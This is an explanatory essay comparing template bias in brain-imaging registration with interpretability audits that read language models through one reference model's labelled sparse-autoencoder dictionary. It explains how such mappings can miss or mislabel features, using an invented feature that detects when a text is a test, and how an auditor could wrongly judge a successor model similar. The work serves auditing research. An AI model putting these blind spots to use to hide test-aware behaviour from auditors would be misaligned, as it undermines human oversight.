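# Template bias in interpretability: reading AI models through one reference model family

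## Templates in brain imaging and reference models in interpretability

Template bias is systematic error that arises when a reference resembles some of the things measured more than others. The term comes from brain imaging, where researchers compare people by warping each scan onto a standard brain image, the template, so that the same coordinates refer to the same anatomy in everyone. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, have begun to do something similar with language models. They label the internal workings of one model in detail and then use those labels to describe other models. The labelled model belongs to a model family, a group of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. If an auditor has to judge whether a new model is safe using only labels from Gemma, the labels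 may give a less accurate picture of a model that is unlike Gemma.

Brain researchers have studied their own version of that question since the early 1990s, and the history of their templates helps explain it.

### Why brain researchers use a template

No two brains have the same shape, so the same point, measured from the centre of the head, can fall in grey matter in one person and in fluid in another. To average scans from different people, researchers need a way to match locations across brains. Holla, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *A series of five population‐specific Indian brain templates and atlases*, describe the usual solution, which is to align every brain to a single template so that corresponding structures have the same coordinates.

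Registration aligns an image of an individual brain with the template. The most basic form, according to *Talairach Coordinate Space*, adjusts nine numbers, which set the brain's position, orientation and size along three axes. More elaborate methods also bend the image locally and can in principle make a separate adjustment for each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. After registration, a researcher studying brain activity can read off the average signal in each named region, a step that *CerebrA, registration and manual label correction of Mindboggle-101 atlas for MNI-ICBM152 template* describes as routine. The template's size, shape and tissue contrast affect how well the alignment works, so the choice of template matters at every later stage.

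### From one brain to MNI152

In 1988, Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published the brain atlas that set the pattern for later templates. *Probabilistic MRI Brain Anatomical Atlases Based on 1,000 Chinese Subjects* reports that they built it from the postmortem brain of one 60-year-old French woman, examined in slices 3 to 4 millimetres apart. Talairach had first developed a coordinate system to guide deep-brain surgery, and imaging researchers adopted the later atlas because it offered both coordinates and detailed anatomical names. Its makers knew its limits, and the foreword calls the method "valid with precision only for the brain under consideration" (quoted in Dickie, Shenkin and colleagues, 2017, *Whole Brain Magnetic Resonance Image Atlases*).

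The names also had a weak basis. The atlas marks Brodmann areas, the numbered regions into which Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex in 1909 based on its cell structure. Talairach and Tournoux did not study their specimen under a microscope. They estimated where each area would lie from pictures of Brodmann's map, according to MRC CBU's *The MNI brain and the Talairach atlas*, a guide from a brain research unit in Cambridge.

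In the early 1990s, researchers at the Montreal Neurological Institute (MNI) set out to replace the single brain of the Talairach and Tournoux atlas with an average. They marked the atlas's landmarks by hand in scans of healthy young people, then scaled each scan so that its landmarks roughly matched the atlas's. They averaged these scans and used the result as the target for a second, automatic round of linear registration, which produced MNI305, an average of 305 people's brain scans.

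Accounts of the second round differ. The Montreal Neurological Institute's *MNI Average Brain (305 MRI) Stereotaxic Registration Model* reports that the software refitted each original scan to the first average. MRC CBU and *Perspectives on Optimized Transcranial Electrical Stimulation Based on Spatial Electric Field Modeling* (Gomez-Tames and Fernández-Corazza, 2024) report instead that the researchers fitted 250 scans by hand, registered only a further 55 automatically, and averaged the two groups. Either way, the software matched scans to the hand-fitted average, whose landmarks came from the French woman's brain.

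The 305 people, 239 men and 66 women, were all right-handed and had a mean age of 23.4. Their average brain did not match the old atlas closely, probably because the atlas brain had an unusual shape that simple scaling could not reproduce. The MNI brain is about 5 millimetres taller and 5 millimetres longer than the atlas brain, and its temporal lobes, at the lower sides of the brain, reach about 10 millimetres deeper. According to MRC CBU, the coordinates −8, −76, −8 lie well inside the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, in the MNI brain, but in fluid in the Talairach atlas. MNI305 is also somewhat larger than most individual brains, because linear registration leaves people's folds misaligned and averaging them blurs the edges outward.

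MNI152 followed in 2001. The Montreal Neurological Institute registered 152 newer scans to MNI305, again with a nine-parameter linear fit, and averaged them. The new scans had better contrast and covered the top of the brain and the bottom of the cerebellum more fully. The institute's *Linear ICBM Average Brain (ICBM152) Stereotaxic Registration Model* lists 86 men and 66 women aged 18 to 44, with a mean age of 25. Of the 145 whose ethnic background it gives, 129 were Caucasian, 15 Asian and one mixed. SPM, a widely used analysis package, took MNI152 as its standard from SPM99 onward.

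The coordinates in many modern studies therefore derive, through two averages of young adults' brains, from the brain of a single older woman. They inherit mostly its coordinate frame. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* warns that a brain counts as being in "Talairach space" once two small landmarks and the midline are in the right position, regardless of its size or shape.

### Activations, features and labels

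A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers called activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers that each produce 2,304 numbers per token, according to a table in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026). One of these numbers alone is usually hard to interpret, because many unrelated concepts can affect it. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in the activations that respond to a recognisable concept.

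The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations, which in simplified notation are:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the original list of activations and x̂ is its reconstruction. The list f holds one number for each feature and is much longer than x, but the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each nonzero entry of f. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activations, and the columns together form the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call these learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the concepts the model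 is presumed to use. This caution is reasonable because the directions are trained only for accurate and sparse reconstruction.

When Gemma 2 2B processes a chess commentary, it turns the text into activations. At layer 20, one published SAE rewrites these activations using a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which about 71 are active at a time on average. Feature 13419 has the label "Chess-related terminology and figures", so a researcher would expect it to be active. Such labels can be written automatically by a second language model, which processes the passages that activate a feature most strongly and drafts a description of what they have in common. The description is a hypothesis, and developers tend to word it as one. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a feature that "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails".

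### The cost of starting again with each model

A dictionary of this kind covers one layer of one model, so covering a whole family is a large engineering project. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. They used more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

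When Gemma 3 came out, Google DeepMind had to train a new set of dictionaries, storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* attributes this volume to the release having separate dictionaries for every layer of ten models, five sizes in two versions each. The team could save some effort by adapting each base model's dictionaries to its chat version, but it still had to repeat the work for each size.

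Training time also multiplies in smaller projects. In *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), one training run on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model took about three hours. The project needed three runs for each of 18 layers, or roughly 160 hours in total, not including the time to label features.

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, call this repeated work a "transparency tax" and propose to do it only once. They build a good labelled dictionary, which they call a Concept Atlas, for one reference model, then fit a mapping between that model and each subject model, the model an auditor wants to understand. Fitting the mapping requires only shared inputs, which are texts given to both models so that their activations can be compared. They report a saving of one to two orders of magnitude, and have used a Gemma dictionary in this way to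 read GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models.

A reference model appeals to auditors because developers release models faster than outside researchers can build dictionaries for them, and Google DeepMind has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. This argument may weaken, though, since public dictionaries already exist for one Llama model as well as for Gemma. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) also finds that researchers can often train SAEs on far less data than is customary if they match the amount to their purpose.

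### The two practices side by side

The steps correspond closely enough to set out in a table.

| | Brain imaging | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Template, such as MNI152 | Reference model, such as Gemma 2 2B |
| Object of study | One person's scan | Subject model |
| Material for the match | Landmarks or image brightness | Activations on shared inputs |
| Fitting step | Registration | Mapping between activations |
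| Source of names | Anatomical labels | Feature labels |

Both fields transfer labels in much the same way. A brain template has no labels of its own, as *Magnetoencephalography Atlas Viewer for Dipole Localization and Viewing* points out. Software fits a person's scan to the template, then reverses the transformation to carry an atlas's labels into that scan. Similarly, an auditor using a Concept Atlas to look for signs of deception picks the reference features with relevant labels and sends them through the mapping, which scores each part of the subject model by how closely it lines up with them.

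Poor labels are a separate problem from poor fit, and imaging researchers have measured them separately. *The Brain Atlas Concordance Problem* (Bohland, Bokil and colleagues, 2009) compares the regions that eight labelling schemes produce on a single brain. On average, a region from one scheme overlapped with about five regions in another, and some pairs of schemes agreed no better than chance. Names were a poor guide to which regions matched. About 33 per cent of the region that one atlas calls Superior Temporal lay inside a second atlas's Superior Temporal Gyrus, and 36 per cent lay inside its Middle Temporal Gyrus. Labelling does not account for all of the disagreement, because some of the schemes also used different templates and registration methods, but two labellers working directly on the same image could still draw different borders. Feature labels, which a language model drafts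 from a sample of texts, probably have the same problem.

### Where the analogy is weak

Human brains grow according to a shared developmental plan and occupy the same physical space. Every healthy brain has a left and a right, a front and a back, and a hippocampus in about the same place. Therefore, nine numbers are enough for a rough fit, and researchers can measure the remaining error in millimetres.

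Language models have no such shared structure. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 768 activations per token in each, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096. Models from the same developer also differ, and the Gemma models in the same table range from 1,152 to 3,584 activations per token in each layer. The design of a 12-layer model doesn't determine which of its layers corresponds to layer 20 of a 26-layer model, so the researcher has to choose. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, also differ between families, so the activations of two models may not match up word by word. Puri and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only the highest value of each activation in a text, which makes the lists comparable but discards where in the text that value occurred.

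Reference models differ more deeply from brain templates in their axes. In principle, an engineer could rotate a model's main activation space and correct for the rotation in the surrounding weights, with little or no change in the model's output. The directions that researchers name therefore come from the dictionary, and dictionaries vary. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the same model and checked how many features reappeared. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent matched. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title using dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

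When an auditor finds a mismatch because a concept is missing from a Gemma dictionary, the concept may be missing from Gemma itself, or the SAE may have divided Gemma's activations into different features on that training run. Brain researchers face part of this problem when they choose among labelling schemes, but the underlying tissue stays the same and they can re-examine it.

The comparison with brains can suggest hypotheses about models but cannot settle them. Concern about template bias is well documented in brain imaging. Dickie and colleagues warn that an atlas made only from younger people can bias studies across the life course, for instance by overexpanding or distorting older brains. Holla and colleagues note that the MNI templates represent a typically Western population, although brain shape varies across the world. Most direct evidence on template bias concerns brains, and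 few researchers have yet tested whether a dictionary from one model family distorts the interpretation of another.

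## What a mapping onto one reference model can lose

To read a subject model through a reference model, an auditor must first fit one to the other, and every standard method discards something. The auditor can work out from the mathematics what might be lost before running any experiments.

### Fitting one model's activations to another's

Both models process the same texts. For each text, a researcher records the subject model's activations as one row of a matrix S and the reference model's as the corresponding row of a matrix R. Each column holds the values of one activation or feature across all the texts. Puri and colleagues fitted their mappings on 500,000 texts. If the subject is Llama 3.1 8B and the reference is a Gemma dictionary of 16,384 features, both matrices have 500,000 rows, and S has 4,096 columns while R has 16,384.

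The mapping is a third matrix, T, with one row for each column of S. Puri and colleagues treat each of those columns as a subject feature, and its row in T works like a recipe, listing how much of each reference feature to add to reproduce it. The simplest way to choose T is least-squares regression, which makes this error as small as possible:

‖S − RTᵀ‖²

Here Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squares of every entry. If no reference feature is redundant, the solution is Tᵀ = (RᵀR)⁻¹RᵀS. Regression fits each row of T separately and doesn't limit its length, so a subject feature that has nothing in common with the reference gets a row close to zero.

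Orthogonal Procrustes is stricter. In its standard form, it requires both models to have the same number of activations and the mapping to be a rotation or reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles. It minimises ‖S − RQ‖² subject to QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix.

Schönemann (1966), in *A generalized solution of the orthogonal procrustes problem*, solved it. Multiplying out the error gives

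‖S‖² + ‖R‖² − 2 tr(QᵀRᵀS)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes that trace as large as possible. The matrix RᵀS records how strongly each reference activation varies together with each subject activation. Its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ, sorts this information into pairs of directions, one from each model, and lists the strength of each pair in Σ. The solution, which *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) also states through this decomposition, is Q = UVᵀ.

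The Procrustes solution does not include Σ, so it lines up each direction with its partner at full length, however weakly the two vary together.

Language researchers later used such maps on word vectors, aligning the vocabularies of two languages with the help of a small bilingual dictionary. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, notes that using Procrustes beyond that setting requires equal numbers of dimensions, a linear relationship and paired examples. Running both models on the same inputs provides the paired examples. But models from different families often have different numbers of dimensions, and the relationship between them may not be linear.

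### A direction the reference lacks

Suppose that two models line up perfectly wherever they overlap, and that one subject feature points along

w = 0.6a + 0.8b

where a and b have length 1 and are at right angles. The reference has direction a, with the label "fictional stories". It has nothing that corresponds to b, which in the subject model responds to signs that a text is a test. The concepts are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any pair.

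The squared length of w is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reference can reproduce only 0.6a, so it loses 64 per cent of the squared length. An attentive auditor could still notice the loss, because 0.6a has length 0.6 instead of 1. But if the next step rescales it to length 1, 0.6a becomes a, and the feature appears to represent only "fictional stories", although the larger part of it responds to tests.

Regression gives the same result. If the activations along a and b are uncorrelated across the shared texts and have equal variance, the regression weight on "fictional stories" is 0.6, and that concept explains 36 per cent of the feature's variance. Whichever method they use to fit T, Puri and colleagues divide each row by its length before searching for a concept. This makes scores comparable between features, but it also makes a row of length 0.06 look as trustworthy as one of length 0.6.

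A mapping can fit well overall and still miss a direction completely. Suppose that 99 per cent of the variance in the subject's activations lies in directions that the reference reproduces exactly, and the other 1 per cent lies along a single direction that is uncorrelated with everything in the reference. Regression can do no better than predict the average for that direction, so it explains 99 per cent of the variance overall but none of the variance along that direction.

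One per cent of the variance can also include many directions. If variance were spread evenly over Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 activations, 1 per cent would cover about 41 of them. Rare features can account for even less variance. A feature that is active with strength h on one text in a thousand, and inactive on the rest, adds only about h²/1,000 to the variance, however much it changes the model's behaviour on that one text.

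A readout is a rule that predicts something about a text from a model's activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance between two models limits how much their readouts can differ on average. The limit applies only to the average, so the particular readout an auditor needs could still fail.

### Descriptions of fixed length

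In Atlas-Alignment, the method of Puri and colleagues, the matrix T has one row for each subject feature and one column for each atlas feature. T is usually not square, so their version of Procrustes requires TTᵀ = I. The diagonal entries of TTᵀ are the squared lengths of T's rows, so every row must have length 1. Each row describes one subject feature in terms of the atlas's labelled features, so a subject feature with no counterpart in the atlas still gets a description of full length. Regression would give it a row near zero.

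Where the weight falls depends on the shared texts. Suppose we map only the feature w onto an atlas with two features, "fictional stories" and an unrelated one. If both atlas features vary equally across the texts, the mapping with the smallest error puts all the weight on "fictional stories", which exaggerates a correct label. If the unrelated feature hardly varies, weight placed on it barely changes the prediction, so the mapping with the smallest error puts about 0.6 on "fictional stories" and 0.8 on the unrelated feature, which adds an irrelevant label. Neither description shows that anything is missing. A real fit has to balance thousands of features at once, so its results will be less clear-cut.

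The zeros in I also force the descriptions of any two subject features to be at right angles, even if the features respond to almost the same thing.

Procrustes still outperformed regression in most of Puri and colleagues' comparisons, which suggests that its constraint helps with concepts that both models have. The difficulty is with concepts that only the subject model has.

### What the residual could reveal

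The residual is the part of the subject's activations that the mapping does not reproduce, E = S − RTᵀ. After regression, it has no linear relationship with the reference on the texts used for the fit. An auditor could calculate the unexplained share of each subject feature, which would be 64 per cent for w, and then read the texts with the largest residuals, many of which would be tests in the example. An auditor could also train a small dictionary on the residual alone. After Procrustes, the residual is harder to interpret because it also contains errors created by the length constraint.

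Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, found useful structure in a related kind of residual. From each layer of a language model, they subtracted whatever a linear map could predict from the previous layer, then compared the remainders for sentences and their translations. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the remainders matched across languages better than the full activations did in most layers. This shows that what a linear map fails to predict can be more than noise, but the maps were between layers of one model, so the finding does not carry over directly to maps between two models.

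A residual can reflect missing concepts, but it also contains noise, nonlinear relationships, and variation that the reference's own dictionary did not capture. The auditor should also measure it on texts not used to fit the regression, because with 16,384 reference features and only 10,000 texts, the regression could in principle reproduce any subject feature perfectly and leave no residual.

### Four errors

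The simplest error is a missed concept. If a subject feature points along b alone, regression gives it a row near zero and the overall fit hardly changes. A query in Atlas-Alignment is a list of weights on atlas features, so an auditor cannot search for a concept that the atlas has no features for.

A wrong label can come from partial overlap, as with w, or from coincidence in the shared texts. Suppose a subject feature responds only to tests, and many tests in the shared texts are multiple-choice. Its correlation with the reference feature "multiple-choice questions" might be 0.5. If that is the only correlation and both features have the same variance, regression assigns a weight of 0.5, which explains 25 per cent of the subject feature's variance. After rescaling, the label is just "multiple-choice questions", which will mislead the auditor when the model processes a test in another format.

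The opposite mistake is a false difference, in which both models contain the same information but the mapping finds no match. Suppose a reference activation r is distributed symmetrically around zero and a subject activation equals r². Then r determines the subject activation exactly, but their covariance is the average of r³, which is zero, so a linear map finds no relationship. The mapping also finds no match for a concept that the shared texts never mention, because the relevant columns of S and R do not vary.

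False similarity arises when an auditor compares two subject models through one reference. Suppose the first model has the feature 0.6a + 0.8b and the second has 0.6a + 0.8c, where the reference lacks b and c and all three directions are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of the two features, which runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones, is 0.36. After mapping and rescaling, both features become a, so their similarity is 1. It would still be 1 if the second feature were 0.6a − 0.8b, although the true similarity would then be −0.28. This is probably the most serious error for an auditor who has approved one model and wants to know whether its successor is similar.

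### Exclusive relative to what?

A finding that one model has a feature another lacks depends on which maps between them the researcher allows. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a set of permitted transformations and then find the one that brings the two models' activations closest together. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) calls the differences that a comparison should ignore "nuisance transformations", which for the Procrustes distance include rotations and reflections.

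Suppose a feature in the subject model equals (r₁ + r₂)/√2, where r₁ and r₂ are uncorrelated reference activations with the same variance. The best match to a single reference activation has a correlation of 0.71 and explains half the feature's variance, so the feature looks partly exclusive to the subject model, even though a rotation of the reference activations would explain all of its variance.

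| Permitted map | What it can correct | What can still look exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | The order of the activations | A concept spread over several activations |
| Rotation or reflection | The direction of the axes | A concept whose relative strength differs |
| Any linear map | Turning, stretching and mixing | A concept with a curved relationship, such as r² |
| Flexible non-linear map | Almost any dependence | Only what the reference's activations do not determine |

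The most flexible map is not always the best. Both models read the same text, so if the reference model's activations preserve that text well enough, a flexible map could compute the subject model's feature from them even though the reference model never computes it. Almost no feature would then count as exclusive to the subject model. Brain researchers face a similar choice about flexibility in registration, the alignment of brain images, because local warping can remove real differences along with the misalignment.

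The shared inputs also limit the result. Puri and colleagues used short passages, averaging 120 characters, or about 30 tokens. A feature that activates only late in a long conversation would hardly vary on such texts, so no method could place it reliably. The number of texts also matters, and more is not always better. In one of their tests, where a score of 1 means that the correct feature always ranked first, regression fell from 0.85 with 10,000 texts to 0.03 with 500,000, while Procrustes rose from 0.85 to 0.97. Calling a feature "exclusive" therefore means only that it has no counterpart under these maps and on these texts.

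### Coordinates from anchor texts

There is also a way to compare models without fitting a matrix. A researcher chooses a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and runs them through every model. Any other text then gets its coordinates from how similar its activations are to those of each anchor. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, define the coordinates as

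(cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ))

where x is the list of activations for the new text and a₁ to aₘ are those for the anchors. With 300 anchors, every model produces 300 numbers, whatever its size, and the first number always refers to the same anchor. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling a model's activations leaves the coordinates unchanged. Shifting them all by a constant does not, so it helps to centre the activations first. Moschella and colleagues tried this on two separately trained sets of English word vectors. The average cosine similarity between the two versions of a word was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 with 300 random anchors.

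The anchors now replace the reference model, and they can fail in the same way. If no anchor's activations have a component along b, the coordinates of 0.6a + 0.8b are exactly 0.6 times those of a, so a comparison that ignores length will treat the two as identical.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, apply the idea to language models, using 300 prompts from 15 benchmark scenarios as anchors. They use it to transfer directions for behaviours such as refusal from several models to a new one. To steer the new model, they convert the 300 coordinates back into activations by summing the anchors' activations, weighted by the coordinates. They note that this is not an exact inverse.

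The result can only be a mixture of the anchors' activations. After centring, 300 anchors span at most 299 dimensions, so the mapping misses at least 3,797 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. The practical loss may be much smaller, since Maiorca cites several measurements in which activations occupy far fewer dimensions than available. Kim and Han's directions did transfer well among four model families, though poorly to Gemma.

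Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, identify further weaknesses. Random anchors can duplicate one another, which wastes coordinates. Cosine similarity discards the length of an activation, which may carry information, and it magnifies noise in activations close to zero. They replace it with

(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(a − μ)

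where μ is the model's average activation and C is the covariance matrix. This "whitening" rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. They also learn each anchor as a weighted average of many texts. In one test, they trained a sentiment classifier on a German model's coordinates and applied it to a French model's. It scored 67 out of 100 with random anchors and cosines, and 92 with both changes. Whitening would also give a direction with 1 per cent of the variance as much weight as a larger one, at the risk of amplifying whatever noise it contains.

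### Similar geometry without shared coordinates

All these methods assume that the models have similar geometry, meaning that texts close together in one are also close together in the other. Maiorca illustrates this with five training runs of the same network on images of handwritten digits. Plotting each run along its own main axes gives five nearly identical pictures, but plotting all five along the first run's axes gives pictures that do not match.

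Doshi and colleagues distinguish geometric similarity from coordinate alignment. Geometric similarity means that the same items are neighbours in both sets of activations. Coordinate alignment means that the same information lies along the same directions in a common space, so a readout trained on one set works on the other without refitting. Geometric similarity does not guarantee coordinate alignment. Suppose a model stores a meaning m as (m, 0) when it processes one language and as (0, m) when it processes another. The distances between meanings are the same in both languages, but a readout trained on the first half receives only zeros in the second language.

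Doshi and colleagues invented pairs of languages to study when alignment appears. A grammar generates each sentence as a branching tree, starting from an abstract symbol at the top and ending in 16 visible symbols at the bottom. The two languages share the upper rules of the grammar but have different rules and symbols lower down, so a sentence and its translation have the same upper tree. They trained small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, to predict the next symbol. They then trained a linear probe, a simple readout, to recover one of the shared abstract symbols from the activations for language A, and tested it on language B.

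Transfer depended on how often the training sentences mixed the two languages and on how many training sentences there were. In the mixed sentences, each branch below the shared part of the tree switched language with probability ε. The number of sentences needed for the probe to transfer was roughly proportional to 1/ε, so halving ε roughly doubled the data required, because only mixed sentences contain symbols from both languages. Without mixing, more data made the geometry of the two languages similar but did not produce substantial transfer. Similar geometry also appeared between two networks that had each learned only one of the languages.

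The result comes from artificial grammars, but it shows that a high similarity score does not prove that a label or probe will transfer. A fitted mapping could still work. In the example with (m, 0) and (0, m), swapping the two halves is a permissible Procrustes solution, and enough paired sentences would reveal it. The result also suggests a problem inside a single subject model. If that model stores a concept along one direction in English and another in Polish, a mapping fitted only on English texts could label the first correctly and miss the second.

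## Brain scans matched to the wrong population's template

Brain researchers can test for template bias directly by registering the same scans to two templates, one made from people like those scanned and one from a different population, and comparing the results. Scans nearly always need less warping to fit the matched template. Fewer studies have checked whether labels end up in the right place, and the two templates often differ in other ways besides population.

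### Measures of a good fit

The simplest measure is displacement, the distance that registration moves each voxel. *Construction and validation of a brain magnetic resonance imaging template* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) calculates it as the straight-line distance in millimetres between a voxel's original and final positions. Displacement depends on size and position as well as shape. If a template is longer than a brain with the same proportions, points near the front and back still have to move.

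A second measure, the log-Jacobian, captures local changes in volume. Registration moves each point in a scan to a new position. The Jacobian matrix at the original point lists how each of the three new coordinates changes with each of the three old ones, and its determinant is the factor by which a tiny cube of tissue there grows or shrinks. The determinant is 2 for a cube that doubles in volume and 0.5 for one that halves. The log-Jacobian is the natural logarithm of the determinant, which is 0.69 for doubling and −0.69 for halving, so opposite changes have equal magnitude and 0 means no change.

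Researchers average either the log-Jacobian or its absolute value, and the two averages can be very different. If half of a brain's volume grows by 10 per cent and the other half shrinks by 10 per cent, the average log-Jacobian is −0.005, which looks like almost no change, but the average absolute value is 0.10.

The Dice coefficient measures how far two outlines of the same structure overlap:

D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

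Here |A| is the volume that the software labels as the structure, |B| is the volume that an expert outlines by hand, and |A ∩ B| is the volume they share. D is 1 for a perfect match, and 0.70 if both outlines contain 3,000 cubic millimetres and share 2,100. Because the expert's outline does not come from the registration, Dice provides an independent check on the result, unlike displacement and the log-Jacobian, which are computed from the registration itself.

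### Chinese brains and MNI152

For *Construction of brain atlases based on a multi-center MRI dataset* (2015), Liang, Shi and colleagues recruited 2,900 healthy adults from 24 Chinese provinces and kept 2,020 usable scans, from people aged 18 to 76. They made twelve templates, for ages 20 to 75 in five-year steps, and combined them into one, Chinese2020.

The Chinese2020 template is 161 mm long, compared with 177 mm for MNI152. It is also 12 mm lower but only 3 mm narrower, so it looks rounder from above. A Korean adult template is similarly 10 per cent shorter and 9 per cent lower than MNI152 but 1 per cent wider, according to *A Probabilistic Atlas of the Pineal Gland in the Standard Space*.

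Ancestry probably does not explain the whole gap. MNI152 takes its scale from MNI305, which is larger than most individual brains, and a French template in the same comparison is 173 mm long. An earlier Chinese template, made from 56 young men, is 171 mm long, 10 mm longer than Chinese2020. Age cannot explain that difference, because Liang and colleagues' template for 25-year-olds is only 159 mm long. Sex may explain part of it, since men's brains are larger on average, and the way each team built its template may also contribute.

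Liang and colleagues then registered brain scans from ten new Chinese subjects, five men and five women with a mean age of 28, to three templates. They used a linear fit with twelve parameters, nine for position, rotation and scale and three for skew.

| Average size (mm) | Original | After fitting to MNI152 | After fitting to Chinese2020 | After fitting to the Chinese template for age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
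| Length | 149.6 | 173.6 | 156.0 | 154.6 |
| Height | 114.2 | 121.6 | 114.4 | 115.8 |
| Width | 137.3 | 137.6 | 133.4 | 134.6 |

Fitting to MNI152 stretched the brains by 24 mm, or 16 per cent of their length, while fitting to Chinese2020 stretched them by about 6 mm. MNI152 changed their width the least, although none of the width changes was statistically significant. A longer template is expected to stretch the brains more, because a linear fit scales each brain to roughly the template's size. The stretching does not show that corresponding structures lined up less accurately.

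Their other experiment did test accuracy. An expert outlined the hippocampus on the Chinese template, and software warped the outline onto scans of 20 Chinese people. The average Dice overlap with manual outlines of the same scans was 0.758, compared with 0.699 using AAL, a widely used labelled atlas. For two outlines of 3,000 cubic millimetres each, the difference is about 180 cubic millimetres of shared volume.

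The two references differ in more than population. The makers of AAL drew it on a single person's brain, while the Chinese template averages 2,020 brains. Any peculiarity of that brain could make registration harder, even for people of the same ancestry. The two atlases may also define the border of the hippocampus differently, and the manual outlines may follow a definition closer to the Chinese atlas's. A fairer comparison would use an average of many Western brains, with the same expert outlining the hippocampus on both templates.

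### Equal groups and a crossed test

In *Sample sizes and population differences in brain template construction*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) removed several of these differences by building one template from 200 Caucasian adults in the United States (US200) and another from 200 demographically matched Chinese adults (CN200). The templates differed most in the supramarginal and inferior frontal gyri, regions on both sides of the brain that are involved in language. On independent scans, registration and segmentation, which divides a scan into tissue types, were significantly less accurate with the other population's template.

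Yang and colleagues also measured how a template depends on the number of people in it. According to *Understanding variability in brain MRI templates* (Fonov and Collins, 2025), the team drew random groups of 20 to 400 people from 800 Caucasian and 250 Chinese adults and built a template from each group. They modelled the variability of these templates as a power function of the group size n. In its simplest form, a·n⁻ᵇ, each doubling of n reduces the variability by the same proportion, so each added person helps less than the one before. Lee and colleagues interpreted the results as showing improvement up to about 200 people. Someone comparing a template built from many people with one built from few can therefore mistake an effect of group size for an effect of population.

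Another study from the same group, *Constructing and evaluating a cortical surface atlas and analyzing cortical sex differences* (Yang, Bozek and colleagues, 2020), applied the idea to the surface of the cortex. The researchers built a Chinese surface template (sCN200) and a Caucasian one (sUS200), again from 200 people each, and registered 50 other Chinese adults and 50 other Caucasian adults to both. Each group fitted its own template better, so the mismatch can't be explained by one template simply being worse for everyone.

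The researchers measured areal distortion, the base-2 logarithm of a surface patch's area after registration divided by its area before. A value of 1 means the patch doubled in area, and −1 means it halved. Average absolute distortion was significantly lower with the matched template in both groups. Cortical grooves also lined up better in 73 per cent of regions for the Chinese group and 71 per cent for the Caucasian group. The team had already corrected for overall size, so it cannot account for these differences.

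The alignment score was a Dice coefficient measuring how much each person's grooves overlapped with the template's grooves, and there were no manual outlines to compare against. The software had also used the folding pattern to guide the registration, so the score mostly shows how well the software aligned the features it was set up to align.

The scanners differed too. The Chinese scans came from a Siemens Prisma with 0.8 mm voxels and the American scans from a modified Siemens Skyra with 0.7 mm voxels. A template matched for ancestry was therefore also matched for scanner, and even a crossed design cannot separate the effects of ancestry and scanner. To do that, researchers would need to scan people from both populations on the same machine.

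A crossed test would be useful in interpretability as well. A researcher could read Gemma and Llama models through both a Gemma dictionary and a Llama dictionary. This would help distinguish a poor match between dictionary and model from a poor dictionary.

### Separating ancestry from age

Comparisons with MNI152 often mix ancestry with age, because its volunteers were young adults. Holla and colleagues made Indian templates for five age bands from 6 to 60, using 466 scans, and tested each on scans of 20 other Indians of similar age. In every band, matching the scans to MNI152 took significantly more displacement than matching them to the Indian template, both front to back and top to bottom. The left-right differences were smaller, and the 26 to 40 band had none.

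Age alone could produce such a gap in children. Holla and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children's scans needed 2.2 mm of displacement to fit an adult template and 1.7 mm to fit one for their age. But the mismatch persisted in the 19-to-25 age group, which is close in age to MNI152's volunteers, so age is unlikely to be the main cause. Brain size could still contribute, because Holla and colleagues rescaled their templates to the group's real average brain volume and MNI152 has no such correction.

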